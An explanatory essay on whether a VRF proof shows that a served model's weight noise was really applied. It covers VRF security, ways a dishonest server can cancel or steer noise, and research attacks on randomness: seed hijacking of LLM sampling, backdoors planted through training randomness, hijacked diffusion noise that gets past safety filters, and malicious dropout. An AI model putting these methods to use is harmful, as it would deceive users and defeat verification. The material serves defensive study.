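# Whether a VRF proof of correct randomness shows that the randomness was applied to a model's weights

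## Verifiable random functions and a server that randomises its model

A verifiable random function (VRF) lets the holder of a secret key compute an output for any input and prove that the output is correct. Outputs look random to people without the secret key, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. Lotteries use VRFs, as do blockchains that must regularly pick which participant adds the next block and collects the reward.

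Suppose a company serves a language model and says that it adds a little fresh noise to the model's parameters for every request, to make the model harder to attack. Its customers see only the answers. The company could derive the noise from a VRF and send each answer with a VRF proof, a short string that lets anyone with the public key check a VRF output. Every customer could then confirm that the company had computed the random value correctly. Checking whether the company used that value to change the parameters is a separate and harder problem.

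### What a VRF guarantees

*Verifiable Random Functions* (Micali, Rabin and Vadhan, 1999) introduced VRFs to fix a weakness in pseudorandom functions. With a pseudorandom function, the holder of a short secret key can produce values that no efficient test can tell from random ones. But everyone else has to trust those values, because they can't tell if the holder announces some other string instead. Publishing the key would let people check the values, but it would also let them predict every future one. Micali and colleagues wanted a way to prove one value correct while keeping the others unpredictable. They also wanted the proof to work without interaction between the parties or a shared random string that both must trust.

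A VRF consists of three algorithms, described here in notation lightly adapted from *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions* by Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues. Gen produces a public key pk and a secret key sk. Eval takes sk and an input m and returns an output y with a proof π, so (y, π) = Eval(sk, m). Verify takes pk, m, y and π and accepts or rejects.

Correctness means that, for every m, if Gen produced the keys and (y, π) = Eval(sk, m), then Verify(pk, m, y, π) accepts.

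Uniqueness means that only one output can verify for each public key and input. If Verify(pk, m, y₀, π₀) and Verify(pk, m, y₁, π₁) both accept, then y₀ = y₁. The condition covers every public key, including one that a cheater deliberately constructed, which is why Micali and colleagues say one can view the public key as a commitment to the function. (A commitment is a short value that fixes data without revealing it.) Ordinary digital signatures usually lack this property, because many schemes allow several valid signatures on the same message. A signer who wanted a particular "random" value could keep signing until they got a convenient one.

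Pseudorandomness is defined by a game. An adversary gets the public key and can request outputs and proofs for any inputs. It then chooses a new input m*, and a coin flip decides whether it receives the true output at m* or a uniformly random string. The function is pseudorandom if no efficient adversary can guess the result of the flip with probability noticeably greater than 1/2.

That last guarantee does not apply to the owner of the secret key, who can always tell y from a random value by computing it, as Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues point out in *RFC 9381*, a specification from the Internet Research Task Force. Anyone who holds the proof can also tell the difference. The guarantee also presumes that the owner generated the keys honestly. Carnemolla and colleagues show that, in one family of constructions, a malicious owner can build the key from successive powers of a single number.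 The output then depends only on m₁ + 2m₂ + … + n·mₙ, where the mᵢ are the bits of the input. For 256-bit inputs, that leaves about 33,000 possible outputs, few enough to guess.

Even an honestly generated key fixes the function's output for every input once its owner publishes the key. Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling*, describe the resulting attack, called grinding, in which a party with influence over the input evaluates many candidates in advance and submits the one with the most favourable output. A server that holds the key and also picks the input could do this alone. The client therefore supplies a nonce, a fresh value that prevents the server from preparing an output in advance.

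### The elliptic-curve construction

Goldberg and colleagues specify two constructions, one based on RSA and one on elliptic curves, in a document that is informational and not an official Internet standard. The elliptic-curve version relies on the fact that points on such a curve can be added together. The notation k·B means the point B added to itself k times. Computing k·B is easy, but no one has shown a feasible way to recover k from B and k·B for these curves on ordinary computers.

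1. The owner picks a secret number k and publishes K = k·B, where B is a fixed public point.
2. To evaluate the function at m, the owner hashes m to a curve point H and computes Γ = k·H. A hash of Γ gives the output y. (On some curves the owner first multiplies Γ by a small constant.)
3. To prove the result, the owner derives a one-time secret number r, then computes c = Hash(K, H, Γ, r·B, r·H) and t = r + c·k, reduced modulo the size of the group. The proof π is the triple (Γ, c, t).
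4. The verifier recomputes H from m, sets U = t·B − c·K and V = t·H − c·Γ, and accepts if Hash(K, H, Γ, U, V) equals c.

The check works because the secret terms cancel. Substituting for t and K gives U = (r + c·k)·B − c·k·B = r·B, and the same algebra gives V = r·H, so an honest verifier hashes the same values as the owner. Someone who replaced Γ with a different point would have to get the right hash value by luck. The verifier learns that multiplying B and H by the same secret number gives K and Γ respectively.

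On the P-256 curve, the proof is 81 bytes and the output is 32 bytes. At that size, breaking uniqueness should take on the order of 2¹²⁸ operations.

A server generates its own VRF keys, so uniqueness must hold even for keys generated dishonestly. In the elliptic-curve version it does, provided the verifier takes the curve and the point B from the specification and not from the server. If the verifier also validates the public key, and the input contains enough unpredictable data, such as a client's nonce, the output looks uniformly random however the server generated its keys. The RSA version, as specified, guarantees uniqueness only for properly generated keys.

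### Weights, logits and two kinds of chance

A language model is a very large arithmetic expression. Its weights are the numbers set by training, often many billions of them. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as two mappings. E turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and f maps the sequence of embeddings, through the rest of the network, to one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and one run through this arithmetic is a forward pass. The server uses the logits to choose a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

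Most people encounter randomness in a chatbot through the choice of tokens. A server can pick the token with the highest logit every time, which is called greedy selection. Or it can convert the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities, where token i has probability e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), and draw a token at random from that distribution. With random sampling, two identical prompts can get different answers even though the model computed identical logits for the first token.

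Noise in the weights enters well before sampling and changes the logits. It can change the answer even under greedy selection, if the top two tokens were nearly tied. A server may randomise its sampling, its weights, both or neither, and a customer who sees only that answers vary can't tell which.

### Why anyone would randomise the weights

The oldest motive for randomising a model is defence against adversarial inputs. An attacker who knows an image classifier's weights can compute which tiny changes to a picture push the model hardest towards a mistake, and fresh noise changes the result of that computation each time. In *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) used training to set the amount of noise in each layer, and also trained on attacked images. Their small classifier got 45.9% of attacked test images right, and they reported a gain of 6.8 percentage points over training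 on attacked images alone.

Noise without that special training did little for robustness even at the time. An appendix to *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) reports that adding Gaussian noise to every weight of an already trained network did not significantly improve robustness. In *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019) compared four randomised defences, including fresh noise on all the weights. They were surprised that the simplest defence, adding noise only to the input image, worked best.

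In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) later developed a stronger attack, which averaged the attacker's computation over many draws of the noise and many slightly shifted copies of the picture. Against Parametric Noise Injection, a standard ten-step attack had left accuracy at 49.4%. Running the standard attack for a hundred steps cut that to 31.4%, and the smoothed hundred-step attack cut it to 13.7%. Other kinds of defence have also failed against stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen recently published defences of various kinds, even though their inventors had already tested them with attacks tailored to the defence. Weight noise on its own has a poor record as protection against an attacker who knows about it.

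A related reason to randomise a model is to make an attack tuned to one set of weights run against a different set. Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *MorphStrata*, apply this to models that forecast time series. They make a pool of noisy copies of a base model, train each copy further on attacked data, and average the predictions of a few copies chosen at random. On one energy dataset, this cut the forecasting error under a strong attack from 3.865 to 0.079. They leave attackers who adapt to the pool for future work, though earlier defences failed against such attackers.

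Other designs add the noise elsewhere. Hase and colleagues add it to the embeddings of the user's prompt and choose each of the first twenty tokens by a vote across ten noisy runs. This reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak of Vicuna-13B from 94% to 2%, but made ordinary answers somewhat worse. In *RobPI*, Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) add noise to the network's last features and logits to mislead attackers who compare scores from one query to the next. They note that if the noise has zero mean, an attacker can average it away by repeating queries.

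Another reason to randomise a model is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record in the training data can change the probabilities of the outputs. One way to achieve it is to add carefully scaled noise to the trained weights. The guarantee is lost if the operator skips the noise or reveals it, since a recipient could then subtract it. A server that adds noise for this reason therefore couldn't simply give its clients the random value.

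### The running example

Take a server that has published its base weights W, or a commitment to them, along with a VRF public key. A client sends a prompt and a nonce. The server computes

y = VRF(model id, request id, client nonce)

and the proof π. The output y is the seed, from which the server derives all the noise for this request. Since y is only 32 bytes long and the model may have billions of weights, the server needs an expansion G, a public deterministic procedure that stretches the seed into a noise vector with one entry per weight. It then forms the perturbed weights

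W' = W + s·G(y),

where s is a published number that sets the scale of the noise. It runs the forward pass on W' and returns the answer with y and π. The request id should be a counter, or something else the server can't pick after seeing the nonce. Otherwise it could run through ids until it found a seed it liked. Leaving the VRF aside, this is the same recipe that Bhardwaj and colleagues use for their baseline pool, base weights plus Gaussian noise.

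Suppose a model has two weights, W = (1.00, −0.50), and the input is (2, 1). The unperturbed logit is 1.00 × 2 − 0.50 × 1 = 1.50. If the scaled noise s·G(y) for this request is (0.03, −0.02), the perturbed weights are (1.03, −0.52). An honest server would then compute the logit as 1.03 × 2 − 0.52 × 1 = 1.54.

If this is the logit of one token and the only other token has logit 0, the server should pick the first token with probability 82.3%. Without the noise, the probability would be 81.8%. Greedy selection picks the first token in both cases.

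A search found no deployed or published system that uses a VRF to seed the weight noise of a served language model, so the scheme is hypothetical. Evidence about how well outsiders can check that a server applied its randomness as promised comes from similar schemes, which use randomness in dropout masks (random patterns that switch off parts of a network), prompt embeddings, differential-privacy noise or token sampling.

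A client can hold an answer, the three inputs to the VRF, the seed y and a proof π that verifies, and still not know whether the forward pass behind that answer ran on W + s·G(y), on plain W, or on W plus some other noise. The VRF proof doesn't show which, because W appears nowhere in the verifier's equations. Evidence that the forward pass ran on W + s·G(y) would be a proof of application. Candidates range from recomputing the logits to attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of the code it loaded.

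## What the VRF proof establishes and what it leaves open

A customer of the randomising server has two claims to check, and the VRF proof settles only one of them.

| | Seed claim | Application claim |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | y is the VRF output on this request's input, under the server's public key | The answer came from a forward pass on W + s·G(y) |
| Data it concerns | Public key, input, y, π | Base weights, noise scale, expansion, y, prompt, answer |

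### Why the seed claim does not imply the application claim

Compare two servers with the same VRF key. The honest one computes (y, π) = Eval(sk, m) for the request's input m, runs the model on W + s·G(y), and returns the answer with y and π. The lazy one also computes (y, π) = Eval(sk, m), but then runs the model on plain W. Now take any test that a verifier might apply to the public key, m, y and π. Both servers supply exactly the same data, so

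Pr[test accepts the honest server] = Pr[test accepts the lazy server].

VRF verification always accepts the honest server, so it always accepts the lazy one too. The argument doesn't depend on how Eval builds π, so a stronger VRF wouldn't help.

A verifier who also looks at the answer does slightly better, since the two acceptance probabilities can then differ, but by no more than the distributions of the answers differ. In the two-weight example, random sampling returns the first token with probability 82.3% on the honest server and 81.8% on the lazy one. The gap before rounding is about 0.6 percentage points, so no test on a single answer can separate the servers by more than that. Under greedy selection, both servers always return the first token, so the gap is zero.

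The VRF's evaluation function, Eval, does not take the model's weights as input. To save work, a server could therefore substitute a smaller model or a canned reply, and the proof would still verify. It could even compute the VRF output, y, after sending the answer.

Applying a value to the weights also doesn't show that the value was correct. A server could choose a value it likes and perturb the weights with it exactly as promised, but it would have no valid VRF proof for that value. VRF verification would catch this server, but not one that computes the correct value and never applies it.

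Lee, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Dropout*, make the same point about training a model on someone else's computers: "VRFs alone do not certify that the sampled randomness was actually used". Their example is a trainer who presents a valid proof but applies a different dropout mask. They add a separate proof that the trainer applied the correct mask.

### The links between the seed and the text

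A server can depart from the promised procedure at nearly all of the several steps between the seed and the text the customer reads, and the VRF proof will still verify.

| Link | What the honest server does | Departures that leave the VRF proof valid |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Computes y from the request's input | None, if the VRF has uniqueness |
| Expansion | Stretches y into the noise vector G(y) | Using another generator, or noise with the wrong distribution |
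| Perturbed weights | Forms W + s·G(y) | Setting s to zero, or perturbing only a few layers |
| Forward pass | Runs the perturbed weights on the client's prompt | Running W or a cheaper model, or adding hidden text to the prompt |
| Token sampling | Draws tokens by the announced rule | Redrawing until a preferred token comes up |
| Returned text | Sends everything the model produced | Cutting the text short, or editing it |

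The VRF proof covers only the seed. Expanding the seed into noise is the easiest remaining step to check, because a client with y can run the public procedure G and obtain the whole noise vector. But the client learns only which noise the server should have used.

G also needs an exact specification, down to the rounding, since two software libraries can turn the same seed into different "Gaussian" numbers. A badly designed expansion can also produce biased output from a perfect seed. *Themis Consensus Extension* (Siddiqui, Nowakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a blockchain in which a VRF-derived seed shuffles the pending transactions while keeping each sender's own transactions in order. One natural method is to repeatedly pick a sender at random and take that sender's next transaction, but this doesn't make all the permitted orders equally likely, even with an ideal seed. The paper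 calls such details security-critical and recommends that designers specify and test them.

Token sampling also requires random numbers. If the server gets them from a source the client can't check, it can perturb the weights honestly and still steer the text. One remedy is to derive both sets of random numbers from y with different labels, such as Hash("weights", y) and Hash("tokens", y). The client then knows which random numbers the server should have used for both.

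*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for cryptographically proving a language model's entire inference, requires the server to prove that it followed the stopping rule. Otherwise, the server could cut a valid answer short anywhere and the result would still count as valid. *Sable* also requires the client to receive the full input sequence, including any system prompt that the server puts before the client's text. Without it, the proof could cover an input with a hidden prefix instead of the one the client thinks was used.

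### Noise that the server can cancel

Even a perfect proof that the forward pass ran on the base weights plus s·G(y) would be worthless to the customer if the server could choose its base weights after learning y.

In the example, the original weights are (1.00, −0.50) and the noise is (0.03, −0.02). A server that wants to avoid the noise can name (0.97, −0.48) as its base. Adding the noise then gives the original weights, so the server runs the unperturbed model and truthfully reports that it ran base plus noise. Recomputing the logit on the input (2, 1) doesn't reveal the substitution. The named base gives 0.97 × 2 − 0.48 × 1 = 1.46 and the noise adds 0.04, for a total of 1.50, which matches the server's logit.

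This works for a model of any size. To run any weights T it likes, the server names

W* = T − s·G(y)

as its base. T could be the unperturbed model or a different model altogether, provided it has the same number of weights.

A customer who saw the base weights would notice if they changed between requests. But if the company keeps its weights private, the customer sees only a commitment and can't tell from a new one how the weights have changed. The company therefore has to commit to one set of weights in advance and keep that commitment for all requests. If it somehow knew the seed y₁ of a single request when it committed, it could cancel the noise for that request only. On a later request with seed y₂, it would be running T − s·G(y₁) + s·G(y₂). If the noise is Gaussian and independent across requests, its variance around T would be twice what was promised.

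For a similar reason, the VRF key must be fixed before the server sees the nonce. Otherwise the server could generate a thousand key pairs, compute the seed under each, and publish the key whose seed it preferred. Every key would be properly generated and every proof would verify. The noise scale s and the expansion G must also be fixed in advance, since a server free to choose s could set it to zero and add no noise.

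That gives the order of events:

1. The server publishes its VRF public key, a commitment to W, the scale s, the expansion G and its rule for choosing tokens.
2. The client sends a prompt and a fresh random nonce, and a counter supplies the request id.
3. The server computes y and π, perturbs the weights, runs the model and replies.

Siddiqui and colleagues call the same requirement "commit then randomize". In their blockchain, one participant fixes the set of transactions and the next derives the seed that orders them. Assuming the two don't collude, neither can choose the order. The company in the running example does both jobs, since it holds the weights and the VRF key. Only the client's nonce keeps it from knowing the seed in advance.

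The running example's VRF input contains a model id, which may be no more than a name like "version 3". Replacing it with the weight commitment would make cancellation much harder, even if the server committed late. The server needs W* to cancel the noise from y, but changing W* changes the commitment, which changes y. It would have to find a base whose own seed happened to produce the noise that the base cancels, which is infeasible with 256-bit seeds. The order of events still matters, though, because many commitment schemes mix in a random value to hide the data. A late-committing server could commit to the same W a thousand times and keep the commitment that led to the best seed.

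Solberg binds the seed for token sampling in this way, by hashing together the client's nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy. The hash uses no secret key, so the client can compute the seed before sending anything. This would be a serious drawback for weight noise meant as a defence, because an attacker who knew the weights could try nonces on their own computer until they found noise that suited the attack. There is good reason to use a VRF here, because only the holder of the secret key can compute y beforehand.

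In Solberg's design, a registry publishes the commitment with the model's release, and the client must never get it from the server. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute the commitment and check it against the registry. If they are private, the commitment still stops the company from changing W later, but it does not show whether W is the model the company advertised.

### How random a correct seed is

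The VRF proof shows that y is the correct value of a particular function, which the server chose when it generated its key. This is a narrower claim than "the server used good randomness".

Goldberg and colleagues say that no VRF can guarantee pseudorandomness against a maliciously generated key. The company could use a key that somebody else already knows, or one hard-coded in public software, and anyone with that key could compute every output. With the elliptic-curve construction and a client nonce, the outputs would still be uniformly distributed, but they wouldn't be secret. The company could also generate its key properly and then give a copy to a friend, who could predict the noise for any nonce and prepare an attack against the exact weights the server was about to use. The other customers wouldn't notice, because all the proofs would verify.

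A bad key can also skew the outputs, as in the construction where a malicious owner can shrink the range to about 33,000 values. Giunta and Stewart (2024) proposed a property called unbiasability to rule this out. Informally, nobody should be able to make keys whose outputs on random inputs behave noticeably differently from those of honest keys. They also showed that a familiar method achieves this by hashing a function's output together with some extra data. The function's outputs must be unique, provable and hard to predict, but they don't have to look random. Their proof treats the hash as an ideal random function, which is a common but strong assumption in cryptography.

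Carnemolla and colleagues examined 20 published constructions that avoid that assumption. By their count, 13 fail even the weakest version of unbiasability and all 20 fail the strongest. In some of these constructions, a malicious owner can create two keys whose outputs on the same input always differ by a constant factor. A company with a separate key for each of several models could use such keys to make seeds that look independent but aren't. General-purpose repairs exist, but they require extra computation. Giunta and Stewart's repair needs two evaluations of the underlying VRF plus several other operations.

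For the server in the example, this is mostly a reason to use the elliptic-curve VRF, which avoids such skew if the client validates the key and supplies an unpredictable nonce. The remaining problem is the leaked key.

Refusals are harder to deal with because the server sees y before the client does. If y is unfavorable, the server can withhold it and falsely report a timeout. If the client tries again with a fresh nonce, the server gets a fresh seed. Solberg raises this possibility for token sampling, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that uniqueness doesn't stop a participant from computing the only valid output and then withholding it.

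The refusal rate limits how much a server can gain this way. If it refuses a fraction q of requests, then for any set E of seeds,

Pr[seed in E, given that the server answered] ≤ Pr[seed in E] / (1 − q).

A server that refuses half of all requests can therefore double the share of seeds that favor it, for example from 10% to 20%. A server that refuses 1% can raise that share only from 10% to about 10.1%. So a believable published refusal rate is useful, even though nobody can tell a strategic timeout from a real one.

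Solberg suggests that clients either count refusals for each prompt or send their nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer. It is simpler to retry with the same nonce and request id, which produces the same seed, so the server gains nothing from the first refusal. The server can keep refusing, but the client will notice that it gets no answer. On a blockchain, the other participants can treat a failure to respond as a missed block and fine whoever was responsible. A company's customers would need a contract or have to be willing to switch providers.

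Some refusals are innocent, and a client can occasionally confirm it. Solberg's version of the model uses only integers and has no defined result if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so an honest server has to abort when that happens. If the weights are public, the client can run the same calculation and check whether it fails. Solberg also notes that the nonce has no effect under greedy selection, which removes the motive to refuse because of the seed. This doesn't hold for weight noise, because the seed changes the logits however the server picks its tokens.

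### Signatures used in place of a VRF

Some systems that advertise a VRF use an ordinary digital signature instead. The server signs the request's input with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, and hashes the signature to get the seed. Lee and colleagues do this for their dropout masks, and describe the result as "VRF-like" rather than a standardised construction. OutLayer's *VRF*, a randomness service for programs on the NEAR blockchain, uses the same method.

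The RSA construction that Goldberg and colleagues specify also signs the input and hashes the signature. This works because a properly generated RSA key allows only one valid signature of that kind on each message. Ed25519 doesn't have this property.

In the notation used above for the elliptic-curve VRF, the signer has a secret number k and a public key K = k·B. To sign m, the signer takes a one-time number r and computes

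R = r·B, c = Hash(R, K, m), t = r + c·k,

with t reduced modulo the size of the group. The signature is the pair (R, t). The verifier recomputes c and checks that t·B = R + c·K.

Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, the specification for Ed25519, tell the signer to derive r by hashing the message with part of the private key. An honest signer therefore produces the same signature every time. But the verifier never sees r and can't check where it came from. Suppose the signer picks some other number r′ and computes R′, c′ and t′ from it. Then

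t′·B = r′·B + c′·k·B = R′ + c′·K,

and the signature verifies. The signer can make a new valid signature for practically every choice of r′, of which there are about 2²⁵², and each one hashes to a different seed.

Josefsson and Liusvaara describe Ed25519 signatures as "not malleable", meaning that an attacker who has a valid signature can't turn it into another valid one for the same message and key. This differs from uniqueness because it restricts only outsiders, and in the running example the server is the signer.

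The elliptic-curve VRF also uses a one-time number r, but only in the proof. The output is a hash of Γ, which doesn't depend on r, so a server that picks a different r gets a different proof of the same output. Goldberg and colleagues define a version on the same curve as Ed25519, with the same kind of keys. Its proof is 80 bytes and an Ed25519 signature is 64, so using the signature instead saves 16 bytes but loses the guarantee of a unique output.

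A cheating server can use this freedom to steer particular answers by trying many seeds. Each attempt takes one curve multiplication and a few hashes, plus the work of checking whether the seed suits its purpose. If the server cares about a single logit and the noise is Gaussian, the best of a thousand seeds will typically disturb that logit several hundred times less than usual. The server could also look for a seed that tips a near-tie between two tokens the way it wants. It couldn't find a seed that makes the noise small across billions of weights at once, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of values it wants to control. But as the lazy server shows, it can switch off the noise without a special seed.

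The weakness matters for Lee and colleagues because the trainer holds the signing key, and they assume the trainer may be dishonest and controls the training software. Each of their three tampering tests started from a valid record, then replaced the seed, claimed a different dropout probability, or changed the activations. Checking the signature together with the separate proof of correct dropout detected all three changes, but no test had the trainer sign again with a different r.

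OutLayer's documentation cites the Ed25519 specification and concludes: "The worker cannot retry to get a different result." It gives users five checks, covering the signature, the hash, the request id, the sender and the public key, but none of them can detect a different r. OutLayer instead relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a machine, to prevent retries. The signing key is kept there, and the code is supposed to derive r as specified. This may well be good protection. But the documentation also tells users that they can verify an output without trusting that hardware, when they do have to trust it to rule out a retry. The customer's program could also retry, because it chooses part of the signed message and may call the service up to ten times per run. Unless the contract that checks the result fixes that part in advance, the program could request ten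 values and report only the most favorable one.

Signature schemes can be adapted to avoid the problem. *The XEdDSA and VXEdDSA Signature Schemes* (Perrin), a specification published by the messaging service Signal, extends an Ed25519-compatible scheme so that successful verification returns an output unique to the message and public key. A mistake in implementing a real VRF can also destroy its uniqueness. *Rigging the Vote* (Schorn, 2023) describes an oversight that did so in practice, in the kind of system that blockchains use to select voting committees.

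### What the server can no longer change

If the server uses a real VRF and commits to its key and weights before the nonce arrives, it gets one seed for each request and can't re-roll it. Its only alternative to that seed is to refuse the request.

The proof also ties the seed to the request. A server can't reuse an old proof, because the nonce in it would be wrong. But the proof covers only what is in the VRF input, which in the running example is the model id, the request id and the nonce. A third party reading the records later couldn't tell which prompt the seed was for. Adding a hash of the prompt to the input fixes that. The answer doesn't exist yet when the input is formed, so the server should sign the answer together with the input and y. Without that signature, the server could later deny having sent the answer, or a dishonest customer could attach a made-up answer to a genuine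 proof.

The most useful thing the VRF provides is a definite claim to test. Once W, s and G are fixed, y determines every perturbed weight, so the server can't choose noise to fit an answer it has already given. Suppose the lazy server ran plain W and got a logit of 1.50. If it could then choose the noise, it could claim (0.01, −0.02), which adds 0.01 × 2 − 0.02 × 1 = 0 to the logit and so is consistent with 1.50. With the VRF, the noise must be (0.03, −0.02), which adds 0.04, so the logit must be 1.54.

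## Experiments in which the randomness of a model was tampered with

Researchers have tampered with the random choices of image classifiers, image generators and language models, and the usual checks often missed it. In some experiments, the source of randomness produced numbers that were biased, predictable or deliberately chosen. In others, separate code replaced or ignored the source's output, so even a perfect source wouldn't have helped. A VRF can fix a bad source, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the code uses the output.

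The researchers did the tampering themselves, so their results show what is possible but not how often it happens. Most assume an attacker who slips malicious code into someone else's software, for example through a compromised package. A company that serves its own model already controls the software and doesn't have to break in.

### Bad sources

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to a picture won't change how a model classifies it. The method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture and has the classifier vote on them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the top class's share of the vote and p_B the runner-up's share. Then no change to the picture smaller than

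R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the winner, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 84% to 16%, R is about 0.25. If biased noise shifts the vote to 97.7% against 2.3%, R doubles to about 0.5, although the classifier is no more robust than before.

Dahiya and colleagues altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, so that the noise was lopsided or had the wrong spread. They certified 500 images using the altered generator. The most effective version made the certified radius at least 1.5 times too large for 28% of the images they compared, and 81 times too large in the worst case. Accuracy stayed close to normal, so a user monitoring it would not have noticed the tampering.

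Statistical tests did better, but only with enough data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard set of tests for random number generators. One of the simplest counts zeros and ones, and NIST allows it on as few as 100 bits. A subtler version of the attack still inflated one radius 18-fold, but its bits began to fail this test clearly only when the researchers tested more than about 100,000 at a time. At a million bits, they passed in 299 of 1,000 runs, while NIST expects a good generator to pass in at least 980. If a public method expanded a VRF seed into the noise, anyone with the seed could check the noise exactly, without statistical tests.

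Some bad sources of randomness result from careless design. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveys the random number generators in popular machine-learning software. Keras, a library for building neural networks, uses the fixed string "global_seed" as its default seed. TensorFlow Federated, which trains one model across many participants' devices, seeds some of its privacy noise from the server's clock. A participant who can guess the server's start time to within ten seconds needs to try only about ten million seeds to find the right one and subtract the noise. Using a VRF output as the seed would prevent this if the server kept the output secret.

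Prabhu and colleagues also ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, on noise from a cryptographic generator and from an ordinary one. They tested six privacy settings with ten runs each, with protection against a known rounding problem switched on. DeltaSiege reported 36 violations for the cryptographic generator and 32 for the ordinary one, so it evidently can't detect a weak generator, although it does find other faults.

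More data or a better statistical test won't always help detect tampering. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making tiny changes to it. In one of the paper's constructions, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

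"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that no efficient test can tell a tampered classifier from an honest one, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard, and shows that anyone who could detect the tampering could solve them. It covers two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. The paper leaves other popular training methods as an open question.

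In the running example, the theorem shows why a proof of application also needs a trustworthy seed. The company did execute the training algorithm correctly, so a proof of correct execution would verify. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself, get a proof that the company sampled them correctly, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. A VRF with a client's nonce is one way to stop the company from choosing the numbers.

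### Good sources whose output was replaced or ignored

A program typically chooses a token at random by drawing a number between 0 and 1. In the two-weight example, a number below 0.823 gives the first token and anything higher gives the second. Whoever supplies that number can therefore choose the token without changing the model.

*Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that replaces the random number when the sampling code draws it. The goal was to make the model produce an exact sequence of tokens, and one wrong token counted as a failure. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the attack succeeded in 538 of 540 trials across nine combinations of sampling settings. Both failures involved tokens the model had given a probability below one in ten million. On four newer models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all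 given further training after the initial stage, it succeeded in all 720 trials. The further training changes the probabilities, but the attack takes effect after the model has computed them.

The weights, prompt and logits were unchanged, so checks on any of those would pass. You et al. say that monitoring perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, would also miss the attack. This claim is less convincing, because text full of tokens to which the model assigned low probability should have high perplexity, and they argue from the attack's design without testing a monitor.

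They also present the attack as a weakness of the Mersenne Twister, a generator whose future output an observer can predict after seeing 624 values. They call it the default in PyTorch and other common software for running language models. Prabhu and colleagues found that PyTorch uses it on ordinary processors but uses a different generator, Philox, on graphics processors, where companies usually run large models. Which generator is used makes little difference to the experiment, because the code supplies its own number instead of predicting the generator's output.

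*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same group, describes an attack on image generators. These models gradually turn random noise into a picture. The researchers replaced the function that supplies the noise with one that returned the same values every time, and left the official weights of three Stable Diffusion models unchanged. They measured the similarity of repeated outputs on a scale where 1 means identical. Normal runs of the same prompt averaged between 0.18 and 0.40, depending on the model. Hijacked runs scored 1.00 in every condition, with 100 trials in each.

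The attacker had much less control without knowing the prompt in advance, with similarity of 0.22 to 0.28, against 0.07 to 0.11 with proper noise. The attack evades a check of the weights, and hijacked images also got past an automated safety filter in 98% to 100% of trials. But *DiffusionHijack* goes too far in calling the attack "inherently undetectable", because a user who ran the same prompt twice and got exactly the same picture would know something was wrong. Repeating a prompt is less likely to expose a server that skips its weight noise but still samples tokens at random, because its answers keep varying.

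Tampering with randomness during training can do lasting damage. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) considered a customer who rents computers to train an image classifier. Their malicious version of dropout switched off the right proportion of the network at each training step, and its output values were all ones that honest dropout could produce, but the attacker chose which parts to switch off instead of leaving this to chance.

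| Aim of the attack | Measure | Honest training | Attacked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model learning | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 10 classes of image | 82.8% | 10.5% |
| Stop the model learning | Accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 100 classes | 60.9% | 1.0% |
| Hide one class | Share of CIFAR-100 apples recognised | 80.2% | 0% |
| Make one class unreliable | Share of CIFAR-100 "apple" labels that were right | 81.7% | 47.1% |

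The last attack is the hardest to notice, because overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the honest average of 60.9%. The attacked figures in that row come from the best of several runs, while the honest ones are averages. Yuan and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a real attacker could also repeat the training and keep the best result. A customer who checked each class separately would still see the damage. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the same attack barely worked, lowering the corresponding figure from 97.9% to 95.6%.

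Crude tampering can also be fairly harmless. When the researchers always dropped the first half of each batch of images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only about three percentage points. The serious damage came from choosing dropout masks to suit a goal. Neither a better random number generator nor a VRF proof on its own would have prevented it, because the malicious dropout code didn't need to use random numbers.

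### Why a cryptographically strong generator doesn't help

A cryptographic generator protects against people who see some of its output and try to predict the rest, but not against the program that calls it, which can use the output in any way or ignore it. You et al. point out that in their own attack on token sampling, someone who replaces the call to the generator can make the replacement return any values they choose, however strong the original algorithm was.

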